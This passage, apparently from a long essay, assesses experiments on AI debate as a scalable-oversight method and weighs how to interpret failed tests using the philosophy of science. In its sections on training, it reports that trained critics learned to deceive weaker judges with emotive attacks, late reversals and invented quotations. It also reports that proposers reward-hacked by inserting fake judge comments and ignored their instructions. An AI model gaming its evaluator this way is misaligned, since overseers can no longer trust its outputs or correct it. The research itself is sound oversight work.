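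That experiment tested all the guesses together, though, so it can't show which was right. The group released its data, so someone could show the finished debates to new judges and let a random half also skim the story for 90 seconds. If the debates helped only the judges who couldn't skim, the likely explanation would be that the story was hidden from them.

### How far the successful test followed the proposal

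The 2023 debates departed from the proposal, as the 2022 debates did, so anyone who dismisses the 2022 results for that reason has the same reason to question the 2023 result. Michael and colleagues assigned each debater an answer, where Irving and colleagues had let the AIs choose, and they let the judge take part. Michael and colleagues also dropped the rule that a debater loses when the other side refutes a single point, because honest people misread stories and make other mistakes. In at least one debate, the debater defending the correct answer lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

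The group found these rules through its own pilots. When judges had to stay silent, honest debaters tended to overestimate how clear their case was and stop too early, which left judges with basic confusions. The group's members played both roles in the first pilots and took nearly a year to get from those pilots to final results. The laser builders had to pick up this kind of practical knowledge by trial and error, but here the outside testers acquired it and wrote much of it down in an appendix.

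Their version of debate is also less ambitious than the original proposal. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), Bowman explained that judges should settle on an answer only after seeing a fully satisfactory case for it, and should stay at 50% if one side argues much better but leaves gaps. This won't work for a question whose simplest complete argument is too complicated for any person to follow. Bowman acknowledged that the original proposal was meant for such questions, and thought researchers still had theoretical problems to solve before anyone could build that version.

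The 2023 experiment supports the idea that an opponent helps a judge catch a liar. It provides much less evidence about the 2018 theory's claim that a short debate can stand in for an enormous argument. Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but their debaters could usually settle a question about a story by quoting a few lines, and on average revealed only 3.5% of the text. The OpenAI team encountered the problem in debates about physics, where quoting a text can't settle the question.

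### The missing cross-examination

None of these experiments used cross-examination, the rule the OpenAI team introduced to stop dishonest debaters from exploiting vague words. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute notes that recent human experiments omitted the rule and asks researchers to find out whether people can reproduce its benefit. It warns that such tests need careful design, because the rule relies on a snapshot of the debater's state of mind, which cannot be fully replicated with a human.

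The judge's questions in the 2023 debates only partly substitute for cross-examination. A judge can ask what a debater meant by a word, but the debater has seen the whole debate when answering. The lack of cross-examination should make it harder for the honest side to win, so a success in these debates is stronger evidence for debate, and a failure is weaker evidence against it.

The difficulty applies to human debaters only, since experimenters can copy an AI debater.

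### Judges who already have an opinion

More recent experiments combine AI debaters with human judges. They also address a gap that Michael and colleagues had acknowledged in their own study, where judges had no opinion about an unfamiliar story before the debate began. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports 448 debates and 448 consultancies about claims on COVID-19, a subject on which many people had firm views. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

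*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The debates were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Participants chose between two more specific statements, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

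Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

The headline figures probably overstate the gain. They match 38 of 92 judges answering correctly at first and 53 the second time, since the other participants were in different experiments. The judges started well below the 50% expected from guessing. If some of them were guessing, their score would have tended to rise towards 50% when they answered again, whatever they read in between. In final accuracy, debate led consultancy by about 9 points, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way.

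In two more of the experiments, people read a debate about the statement they were judging before discussing it with others. Based on counts reconstructed from the published percentages, about 48% of the 324 people in all three groups were right before the debate and 59% afterwards. A gain of around ten points is therefore a better estimate than sixteen. The discussions that followed added almost nothing to this gain.

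Results for AI judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

This experiment also bears on the New York group's explanations for its early failures. Carro and colleagues' judges were ordinary online participants who read a finished transcript with a fixed number of turns. Debate still seems to have helped them, though they couldn't question the debaters or ask for another round. Open-ended debates and questions from judges may be useful, but they can't be necessary on every kind of task. The judges also had no source text to skim, which fits the idea that the 2022 result depended on judges being able to see the story. But the debaters were much stronger than anything available then, which could explain the difference just as well.

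None of the 17 authors, most of whom work in Argentina, originated debate. They followed the 2018 proposal only loosely. They assigned the answers, did not train the debaters to win, and left out cross-examination, even though their debaters were AI systems that they could have copied at any turn. An outside group could add cross-examination to the same ten topics and measure the difference. It could question copies of the debaters, so nobody would have to imitate a debater's earlier state of mind.

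## Debate tested and trained with AI judges by other groups

The main experiments with AI judges also leave out cross-examination. The researchers who ran them were mostly interested in scale, and Irving and colleagues had always planned for an AI to do most of the judging. Other groups began by prompting existing models to debate. By 2026 some were training models to win debates, as the 2018 paper proposed, and some of those models learned to fool the judge.

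### Prompted debaters in 2024

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate the QuALITY stories. As in the New York group's 2023 experiment, the judge could not see the story, and software marked genuine quotations. Each debate had three rounds of up to 150 words a side.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
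|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers had consultants argue for both answers to every question, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. The AI judge did barely better, at 54%. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher from a follow-up study says this judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

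Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by having them write up to 16 drafts of each argument and keep the one a second model preferred. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This is evidence for the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when both sides can quote a text.

The human judges did no better when they could question the debaters than when they read a finished transcript. This is evidence against the New York group's suggestion that judges' questions helped its 2023 debates succeed.

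Khan and colleagues wrote that their form of debate was "operationalised differently" from the 2018 game. They wrote that the original was stricter because its judge would rule on one small part of the argument, whereas their judges read the whole debate.

When the story is hidden from the judge, debate may help because the debaters show the judge passages it could not otherwise see, a benefit that doesn't carry over to other tasks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and logic problems where nothing was hidden and the judge's only disadvantage was being a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But on the problems with nothing hidden, judges somewhat weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than when answering alone. On the reading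 tasks, judges did best when they just read the article.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend. When it argued alone, as a consultant, it convinced the judge about as often with a wrong answer as with a right one. When it faced an opponent, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also a few more of the right ones.

### Training a small model to win

The guarantees for debate assume trained debaters, but neither of these studies trained its debaters to win. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had a small model, Llama 3 8B, debate copies of itself about the QuALITY stories. The model wrote alternative speeches for the same side, and training shifted it towards whichever speech left the judge more confident in that side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points,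 which is almost certainly not due to chance. Training consultants the same way produced no such rise.

They also tested what the opponent contributes. In "double consultancy", the judge reads a case for each answer, each written without seeing the other. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so most of debate's advantage came from showing the judge both sides rather than from the debaters' replies to each other. But debate was the only format in which the judge became more accurate as the model became more persuasive.

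### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) dropped the hidden text and the assigned sides. A model called the proposer solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A copy of that model, called the critic, then says whether it agrees. After two rounds of statements, a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and no critic replies.

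They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the verdicts "right" and "wrong". The F1 for a verdict is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of those verdicts that are correct and R is the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. If 60% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 37.5%.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Gain over consultancy (macro-F1 points) | How often the judge checked the solution, consultancy / debate |
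|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% / 53% |

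The last column covers only correct verdicts. On the three successful pairings, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with a critic. A forum reader worried that macro-F1 might favour debate because it gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly split. The team then published plain accuracy, which also rose on the same pairings, by 7.6 to 10.9 points, though these gains were smaller than the gains in macro-F1.

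For a pairing to succeed, the critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. In both failed pairings, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge checked less when given a critique.

The researchers identified these conditions after seeing the results and call them a hypothesis. There were only five pairings, and the conditions always held or failed together, so the results can't show whether both are necessary. The successful judges also may not have worked very independently. With a critic, they scored within 3 points of the critic's own score, and the team later suggested that they were probably rubber-stamping a better critic, despite their high rates of checking. That would be useful if the critic were trustworthy, but dangerous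 if it were dishonest.

In June 2026 the team added problems in the style of mathematical olympiads, and those results show how much the comparison matters.

| Debater and judge | Judge sees only the solution | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

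Debate scored higher than consultancy in every row, but in every row the judge also did better when shown only the solution than after hearing the proposer defend it. Debate clearly improved on showing the solution alone only for the first pairing. On the code and logic tasks, however, debate in the three successful pairings also beat showing the solution alone, by 15 to 19 points.

### Whether this is still debate

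A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments commented that this sounded like a grader with extra scaffolding, not adversarial debate. The team agreed that its version was not adversarial. The researcher was an outside tester, so people other than the originators now also object that an experiment isn't really debate.

The two AIs in the 2018 game may give the same answer, so the critic's freedom to agree is not the problem. Carro and colleagues told their debaters they could not concede, so on this point they departed further from the 2018 text than Elasky and colleagues did.

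But the 2018 game is zero-sum, so one AI can win only if the other loses. In the 2026 version, both can win or both can lose. Under the rewards the team has proposed for later training, a critic that approves a wrong solution loses along with the proposer. The team did not train the models in this experiment, however, and instead prompted the critic to look for errors. Irving and colleagues based their argument for safety on an opponent that gains by exposing lies. The 2026 experiment shows that a cooperative critic can help a weaker judge, but it doesn't test whether competition makes AIs honest.

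### Critics that learned to fool the judge

Two groups tested competition directly in 2026 by training models on mathematics. In both experiments, a proposer wrote a solution, a weaker AI that did not learn judged it, and a critic was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress and to train a separate model for comparison.

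Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau found that the proposer's solutions became more accurate during debate training. With their weaker judge, accuracy rose more than it did in training without a critic, but less than in training on the correct answers. The critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emotive language. When it had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct in the first and incorrect in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The researchers ran each kind of training only once, and they had spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison.

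The solutions could improve while the judgments got worse because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. For example, suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The proposer still gets more reward, on average, for correct solutions.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with a stronger model and harder problems. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached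 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used half of each batch to train the proposer. The three training runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so we can't tell from them how far slower training alone would have delayed the hacking. In another experiment, with a deliberately weakened judge, debates in which the proposer could answer the critic worked better than debates without a reply. This difference is harder to explain by slower training, because both kinds of debate train two players.

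Debate also worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with a limit, critics used bold type and capital letters, and against the weakened judge they invented quotations.

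Some critics had instructions to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. They often did early in training, but by the end they rarely conceded and behaved like critics with instructions to attack. Similarly, proposers with instructions to give wrong answers learned to ignore those instructions. The cooperative critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment might therefore not stay cooperative if researchers trained it to win.

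In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't regard a lying critic as a failure in itself. After training, developers keep only the proposer's first answer, as in the 2018 plan. The two researchers compare the critic to a motivated defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible against the solution whether or not it is right. Irving and colleagues had hoped both players would be honest, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the critic's tricks do "not necessarily inspire confidence".

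These debates also come closer than earlier ones to a state where neither side can gain by changing strategy. Kenton and colleagues had proposers and critics from different stages of training play one another. Neither improved consistently after about 40% of training. But a player can also stop improving because the training method can't find a better strategy.

It is still unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and favouring those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally improved the chosen solutions, but optimising the critic made no measurable difference. In preliminary runs, however, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment's main experiment used only 28 questions, and its optimisation was much weaker than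 full training, so a fixed critic may be enough only until the proposer learns to get round it.

### Whether more rounds help

In 2022, Christiano expected longer debates to succeed where short ones failed. With prompted AI debaters, extra rounds have mostly made no difference. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one and found no significant change. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

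The exceptions come from experiments with training or something like it. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that a rebuttal helped when they weakened the judge, but not with their standard judge. Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals helped with programming and logic puzzles but hurt with formal proofs.

None of this refutes Christiano, who was talking about human judges and reading-comprehension questions. The theory also predicts that extra rounds help only on questions hard enough to need them. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives this as a possible reason why the number of turns made no difference in its test on school arithmetic problems. A fair test would need questions on which one-round debate has been shown to fail.

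### Judge accuracy and other measures

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy, which most debate experiments measure, is the wrong metric. Suppose an AI chooses the right answer 90% of the time and the judge believes whatever it says. The judge is then 90% accurate, but the AI would persuade the judge just as well by lying. They call this arrangement OpenTrust and point out that it amounts to having no oversight.

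They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

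In their small test, debate scored best and consultancy scored below a judge working alone. Consultancy also made judges worse in the olympiad results. Several studies have shown that debate beats consultancy, but that is weak evidence for debate if consultancy is worse than no help. The new measure requires researchers to prompt a model to argue for the false answer, and such a model may be a poor substitute for one that has learned to deceive.

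The training studies can measure the outcome directly by checking whether the proposer's answers improve. Arcadia Alignment argues that this is the result that matters, and the 2018 plan to keep only the opening answer supports that view. Whether the experiment by Wells and co-authors succeeded depends on the measure, because it succeeded on the accuracy of its answers but failed on the accuracy of its judge. But nobody has an answer key for the questions debate is meant for, so developers would have to rely on a judge that had learned to reject correct answers.

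### How outsiders set the standard design

None of the three originators co-wrote any of these eight studies.

| Study | Debaters | Hidden text | Rounds | Judge | Cross-examination | Compared with | Link to the originators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Prompted | Yes | 3 | AI models and people | No | Judge alone, consultancy | Khan thanks Barnes, who worked with Christiano and Irving | Debate better than both |
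| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Prompted | Reading tasks only | 3 | Four AI models | No | Judge alone, consultancy | Brown-Cohen has co-written theory with Irving | Better than consultancy; without hidden text, little or no gain over judge alone |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Trained | Yes | 2 | GPT-4 Turbo, trained on human verdicts | No | Three kinds of consultancy | Michael's 2023 paper thanks Irving and Christiano | Judge 4 points more accurate after training |
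| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2025 | Prompted, with a calculator | No | 2 or 4 turns | GPT-4o mini | No | Judge alone, consultancy, one-sided argument | None among the authors | Debate gave truth the largest advantage |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Prompted; critic may agree | No | 2 | Five AI models | No | Open consultancy, solution only | None among the authors | Gains on three of five pairings |
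| Wells and co-authors, 2026 | Trained | No | 1 or 2 critic turns | Two AI models | No | Proposer alone, training on correct answers | Pfau has co-written work on debate with Irving | Better answers, but critic exploited the judge |
| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | Best of many samples | No | 1 critique, with or without a rebuttal | Open-weight AI models | No | Proposer alone | Pfau, as above | Critic helped; optimising it added nothing measurable |
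| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Trained | No | 1 critique, with or without a rebuttal | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | No | Proposer alone, training on correct answers | Brown-Cohen, as above | Less reward hacking and slightly better answers |

Much of the design came from earlier outside groups. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy and the hidden story in New York in 2023, and Khan and colleagues adopted both. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues based their set-ups and prompts on Khan's wherever they could. Arnesen and colleagues combined the hidden story from Michael's group with Khan's format and prompts, and trained their models on transcripts from both groups. Elasky and colleagues extended Arnesen's code and let the critic choose its side, which Kenton and colleagues had suggested in print. *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* describes a small replication that ran the code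 Khan's group had posted.

These researchers could therefore build on debate without asking Irving or Christiano how to run one. Sharing a design also makes results easier to compare, but it means the studies are not independent interpretations of the 2018 paper. If the New York group misjudged what a fair comparison looks like, the groups that borrowed consultancy repeated the mistake. The judges in the later experiments also evaluate the whole exchange, as Khan's did.

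In many papers on multi-agent debate, such as *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the models have no judge to persuade. When Kenton and colleagues reviewed this work in 2024, they cited a finding that such discussion improves reasoning no more than a majority vote among the same number of answers. That finding is not evidence about Irving and colleagues' proposal, but readers can easily mistake it for such evidence because some researchers now call that proposal multi-agent debate too.

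## What a failed test shows when it may rest on a misreading

The New York group's 2022 experiments had opposing arguments and a judge who knew less than the debaters, as the proposal requires, but left out other parts of the proposal. The arguments didn't help the judges, and nobody could tell from the judges' scores whether the fault was in the proposal or in what the group had left out.

### Why a failed prediction doesn't show where the fault lies

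Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of the early twentieth century, thought every experiment in physics had this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he argued that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own. Physicists can predict what they will observe only by combining the hypothesis with other assumptions, such as those about how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, they learn that at least one of these is wrong, but not which one.

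One of Duhem's examples was the theory that light consists of fast particles. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but an experiment by the physicist Foucault indicated the reverse. Duhem denied that this refuted the idea that light consists of particles, because the prediction also relied on assumptions about the forces acting on them. He thought physicists could have kept the idea and changed those assumptions, if they had considered it worth the trouble.

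The prediction that debate will help a judge also depends on the debaters knowing the subject, the judge being able to follow them, and there being enough turns. Ought faced the problem Duhem described whenever it couldn't tell whether a trial had failed because of the task or the mechanism.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis. Quine held that people can keep any belief "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none could keep that belief by deciding that what they see is a hallucination.

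The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that this shows only what people can do, not what they can reasonably do. On Quine's view, standards of reasonableness are also beliefs that people can revise, so the objection doesn't fully answer him. But people arguing about a debate experiment mostly share the same standards, so Laudan's distinction is useful to them. It is always possible that the judges were too weak, but that explanation deserves weight only if there is some reason to believe it.

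### The dispute over Weber's gravitational waves

Testers can look for the fault by checking their equipment. Collins argued that this can lead them in a circle, which he called the experimenters' regress. His main example was a dispute over gravitational waves.

In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars, which should vibrate slightly as a wave passes. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of Collins's account, gives the rate as about seven detections a day. *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin, 2010) puts this at about a thousand times what physicists expected from Einstein's theory. Six other experiments found nothing.

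To decide whether those six detectors were good enough, physicists needed to know what a good detector would find. But that depended on whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, which they had built the detectors to find out. Weber criticised all six experiments, and some of his critics found fault with five of them.

Weber defended himself in *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, an exchange of letters in Physics Today in December 1974. Richard Garwin of IBM had pointed out that an error in Weber's computer program had created nearly all of the supposed detections in one stretch of data. Weber accepted the error but did not accept that it changed his conclusions. He had pioneered the method, and he objected that Garwin, an outsider, had tested it badly. He said Garwin's detector had a tenth of the mass of his own smallest one and that Garwin had overlooked the importance of temperature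 control. He also wondered why IBM hadn't spent slightly more and built the most sensitive detector in the world.

Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes on the history and philosophy of experiments, thinks physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. The critics put pulses of known energy into their detectors and recovered them from the data, which Weber's method of analysis failed to do. When Weber blamed the critics' method, they tried his on their own data and still found no waves. Weber had also suggested that a passing wave might release energy already stored in the bar, which would make his detectors more sensitive than anyone expected. Ronald Drever and his collaborators checked this by spending two months feeding their own detector pulses too small to detect, and none became detectable.

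Collins answered that he had never called the critics irrational or replication impossible. He meant that Weber could have rejected the test pulses, since an electrical push on a bar may not act like a gravitational wave. One researcher did object that the pulse pushes on one end of the bar, while a wave acts on the whole of it.

Collins and Franklin are easier to reconcile than their argument suggests, and *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) describes the dispute as both social and evidential. Collins is right that Weber could always find another objection. But several of Weber's objections had consequences that other people could check, and the checks kept going against him. By 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected his claim, though he defended it until his death in 2000. (Physicists did detect gravitational waves in 2015, using a different and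 far more sensitive kind of instrument.)

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin calls Weber's case unusual, because physicists can normally calibrate an instrument with a signal that clearly resembles the one they are looking for. Tests of alignment proposals resemble Weber's case, because people can dispute whether a question with a known answer is a good stand-in, as they could with his test pulses.

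### Telling a repair from an evasion

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would prove it wrong. He therefore objected to saving a refuted theory by adding an assumption just for that purpose. But astronomers once succeeded by doing something similar. When Uranus strayed from the orbit they had calculated using Newton's theory, they kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also went wrong, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's theory later explained the orbit.

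Both repairs were respectable, though only one was correct, because astronomers could test each by looking in a particular place. *Popper vs Conventionalism* (Forrester, 2017) quotes Popper's rule that we should test a theory rescued in this way afresh and reject it if necessary. By that rule, a repair is an evasion if it leaves nothing new to test.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper was too hard on scientists who keep a theory after a failed prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he judged whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. Each has a hard core that its supporters don't give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if the adjustments predict surprising new facts and some of those predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating.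 Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, whose supporters explained every failed prediction after the event.

In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of debate is probably the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Its protective belt includes the number of turns, the quality of the judge and the rules for cross-examination. By his standard, the 2025 stability condition was a promising adjustment. It predicts that debate will fail on questions whose best arguments are fragile, a prediction nobody could have worked out from the 2018 paper alone. But a programme is progressive only if some of its new predictions also come true, and nobody seems to have tested this one.

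### How much a possible misreading weakens a result

Lakatos's standard applies to years of work, but someone reading about a single failed experiment needs to know how much to change their mind now. That depends on how likely it is that the testers misread the proposal, and on how a misreading would affect the result.

At worst, a badly designed test fails whatever the truth is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* describes a particle experiment whose original equipment recorded only events that produced a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Neutral currents, a type of particle interaction, don't produce that muon, so the experimenters would have missed them even if they were common. They changed the design only after others stressed to them that it was important to look for neutral currents.

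Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a faithful test fails with probability 0.2 if the proposal works and 0.9 if it doesn't. A misread test fails with probability 0.9 either way. If m is the chance of a misreading, a working proposal fails the test with probability 0.2(1 − m) + 0.9m, and one that doesn't work fails with probability 0.9. The strength of a failure as evidence against the proposal is the second probability divided by the first:

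0.9 / (0.2(1 − m) + 0.9m)

A strength of 4.5 means that a failure is 4.5 times as likely if the proposal doesn't work as if it does. A strength of 1 means that the failure is no evidence at all. The same reasoning gives the strength of a success as evidence for the proposal:

(0.8(1 − m) + 0.1m) / 0.1 = 8 − 7m

The last two columns below show how confident someone should be that the proposal works, if they started at 50%.

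| Chance of misreading | Strength of a failure | Strength of a success | Confidence after a failure | Confidence after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 8 | 18% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 38% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 48% | 63% |

In this example, a misread test seldom succeeds, so a possible misreading weakens the evidence from a failure much more than the evidence from a success. Even with a 50% chance of a misreading, a success is as strong evidence for the proposal as a failure would be against it in a test that was certain to follow the proposal faithfully.

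A failure also gives an author some reason to suspect a misreading. If the chances of a misreading and of the proposal working were both 50% beforehand, a failure raises the chance of a misreading to 62%. That is far too low for the author to conclude from the failure alone that the testers misread the proposal.

Repeating the test helps only if the new testers might avoid the first group's mistake. If five groups interpret the text independently, and each has a 50% chance of misreading it, five failures have a combined strength of about 12. If they all copy one group's design, they are either all faithful or all mistaken, so the combined strength can't rise above 2 however many groups take part. Researchers testing debate with AI judges borrowed heavily from one another, so their combined results are weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be.

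Some misreadings make a test easier to pass, so it can succeed for the wrong reason. In the olympiad experiments, for example, debate beat consultancy for all three pairs of models, but it clearly beat showing the solution alone for only one pair. A tester who mistook consultancy for the intended baseline could report three successes.

If a test has a 50% chance of being misread, and a misread test succeeds with probability 0.9 whether or not the proposal works, the strength of a success falls from 4.5 to 1.7. The strength of a failure rises from 1.6 to 3.3, because the proposal has failed a test that was probably too easy. People therefore need to ask whether the suspected misreading made success harder or easier before they discount a result.

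### Four checks on an author's objection

Often the main reason to suspect a misreading is that the author says there was one. People can check such an objection in four ways without trusting the author or the tester.

**Did the author state the condition beforehand?** Any two experiments differ somehow, so an author who already knows the result can usually find a difference to blame. An author who published the condition before the test can't have chosen it to fit the result. A condition stated afterward may still be correct, as the stability condition may be, but it needs independent support.

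Weber's complaint about the mass of Garwin's detector followed from the theory, because a heavier bar should be more sensitive to gravitational waves. If a condition doesn't follow from the theory, the author could have picked almost any other difference to explain the failure.

**Does the objection predict a new result?** If Weber was right that differences in equipment explained why others had not found gravitational waves, a close copy of his experiment should have found them. Kafka and Schnupp copied it as closely as they could, and their final result, published in 1978, was negative.

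**Would the author have raised the objection against a success?** An author who says the testers built something other than the proposal should also say so when the experiment succeeds. One researcher did in 2026, objecting that the successful experiment by Elasky and colleagues was not adversarial debate. An author who says a test was too hard can fairly welcome a success in it, since the proposal did well despite a handicap.

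An objection can pass these checks and still be wrong, as Weber's was, so passing them justifies another test but doesn't cancel the failure. The table applies the first three checks to some replies about amplification and debate.

| Reply | Stated beforehand? | Follows from the theory? | Predicts a new result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debates need several turns (Christiano, 2022) | Yes, in the 2018 rules | Yes, harder questions need longer debates | Yes, but without saying how many turns |
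| Human debates lacked cross-examination (UK AI Security Institute) | Yes, in early 2020 | Yes, it stops debaters changing what they meant | Yes, adding it should help the honest side |
| Relay players needed 30 minutes each (Shah, 2022) | He found no earlier record of saying so | Not clearly, since the texts allow anything from 20 seconds to a day | Yes, longer turns should work much better |
| A vast organisation could do what small ones can't (Shah, 2022) | Yes, HCH has no size limit | Only if larger groups do at least slightly better than smaller ones | None that anyone can check with people |

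All four replies say that the test was too hard, so their authors could consistently have welcomed a success.

Christiano's reply to Bowman's result is good, but it gives no number, so when Parrish and colleagues got another negative result with two turns, nobody could say whether the reply had failed. In the same discussion, Barnes guessed that the difficulty of justifying implied meanings wasn't to blame for Bowman's result, but the two-turn study later gave some support to the idea that it was.

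The argument from size may be true, but it is the weakest of the four because, as Wentworth pointed out, someone could use it to excuse almost any failure.

### Proposals that nobody can test yet

Sometimes an author is right that no fair test is possible yet. If the Earth goes round the Sun, as Copernicus proposed in 1543, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly against more distant ones over the year. Astronomers did not have telescopes and measurement methods good enough to detect this shift until 1838. But anyone could work out beforehand what astronomers should see with better instruments, so supporters of Copernicus were not evading a test.

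Debate was in a similar position in 2019, when Irving and Askell suggested using people as debaters until AI systems could argue in natural language. AI systems now can, and researchers have run the experiments. Anyone who wants to wait for stronger models before counting a failure would have to say how strong. Otherwise they could ask for a stronger model after every failure, and no experiment could count against debate.

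Iterated amplification is harder to classify. Nobody will ever assemble 2¹⁰⁰ people to see whether an enormous organisation can do what small ones can't, but researchers can already test amplification and distillation on a small scale. A defender who accepted failures in those tests as evidence against the scheme would be treating it as falsifiable.

Christiano later moved on from the scheme to other methods, but the reasons he gave were limits he had found by thinking about it. An outside tester could therefore have read everything he wrote, run a faithful experiment, and still had little influence on whether he kept working on it.

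## Whether originators should decide what counts as a fair test

Testers could ask an originator to approve each experiment in advance, to avoid arguments about whether they misread the proposal, and readers could ignore any experiment the originator rejects. This would make sense if originators understood their proposals much better than anyone else and had no reason to prefer a particular result. Originators often do understand their proposals better, at least at first.

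### The case for deferring to originators

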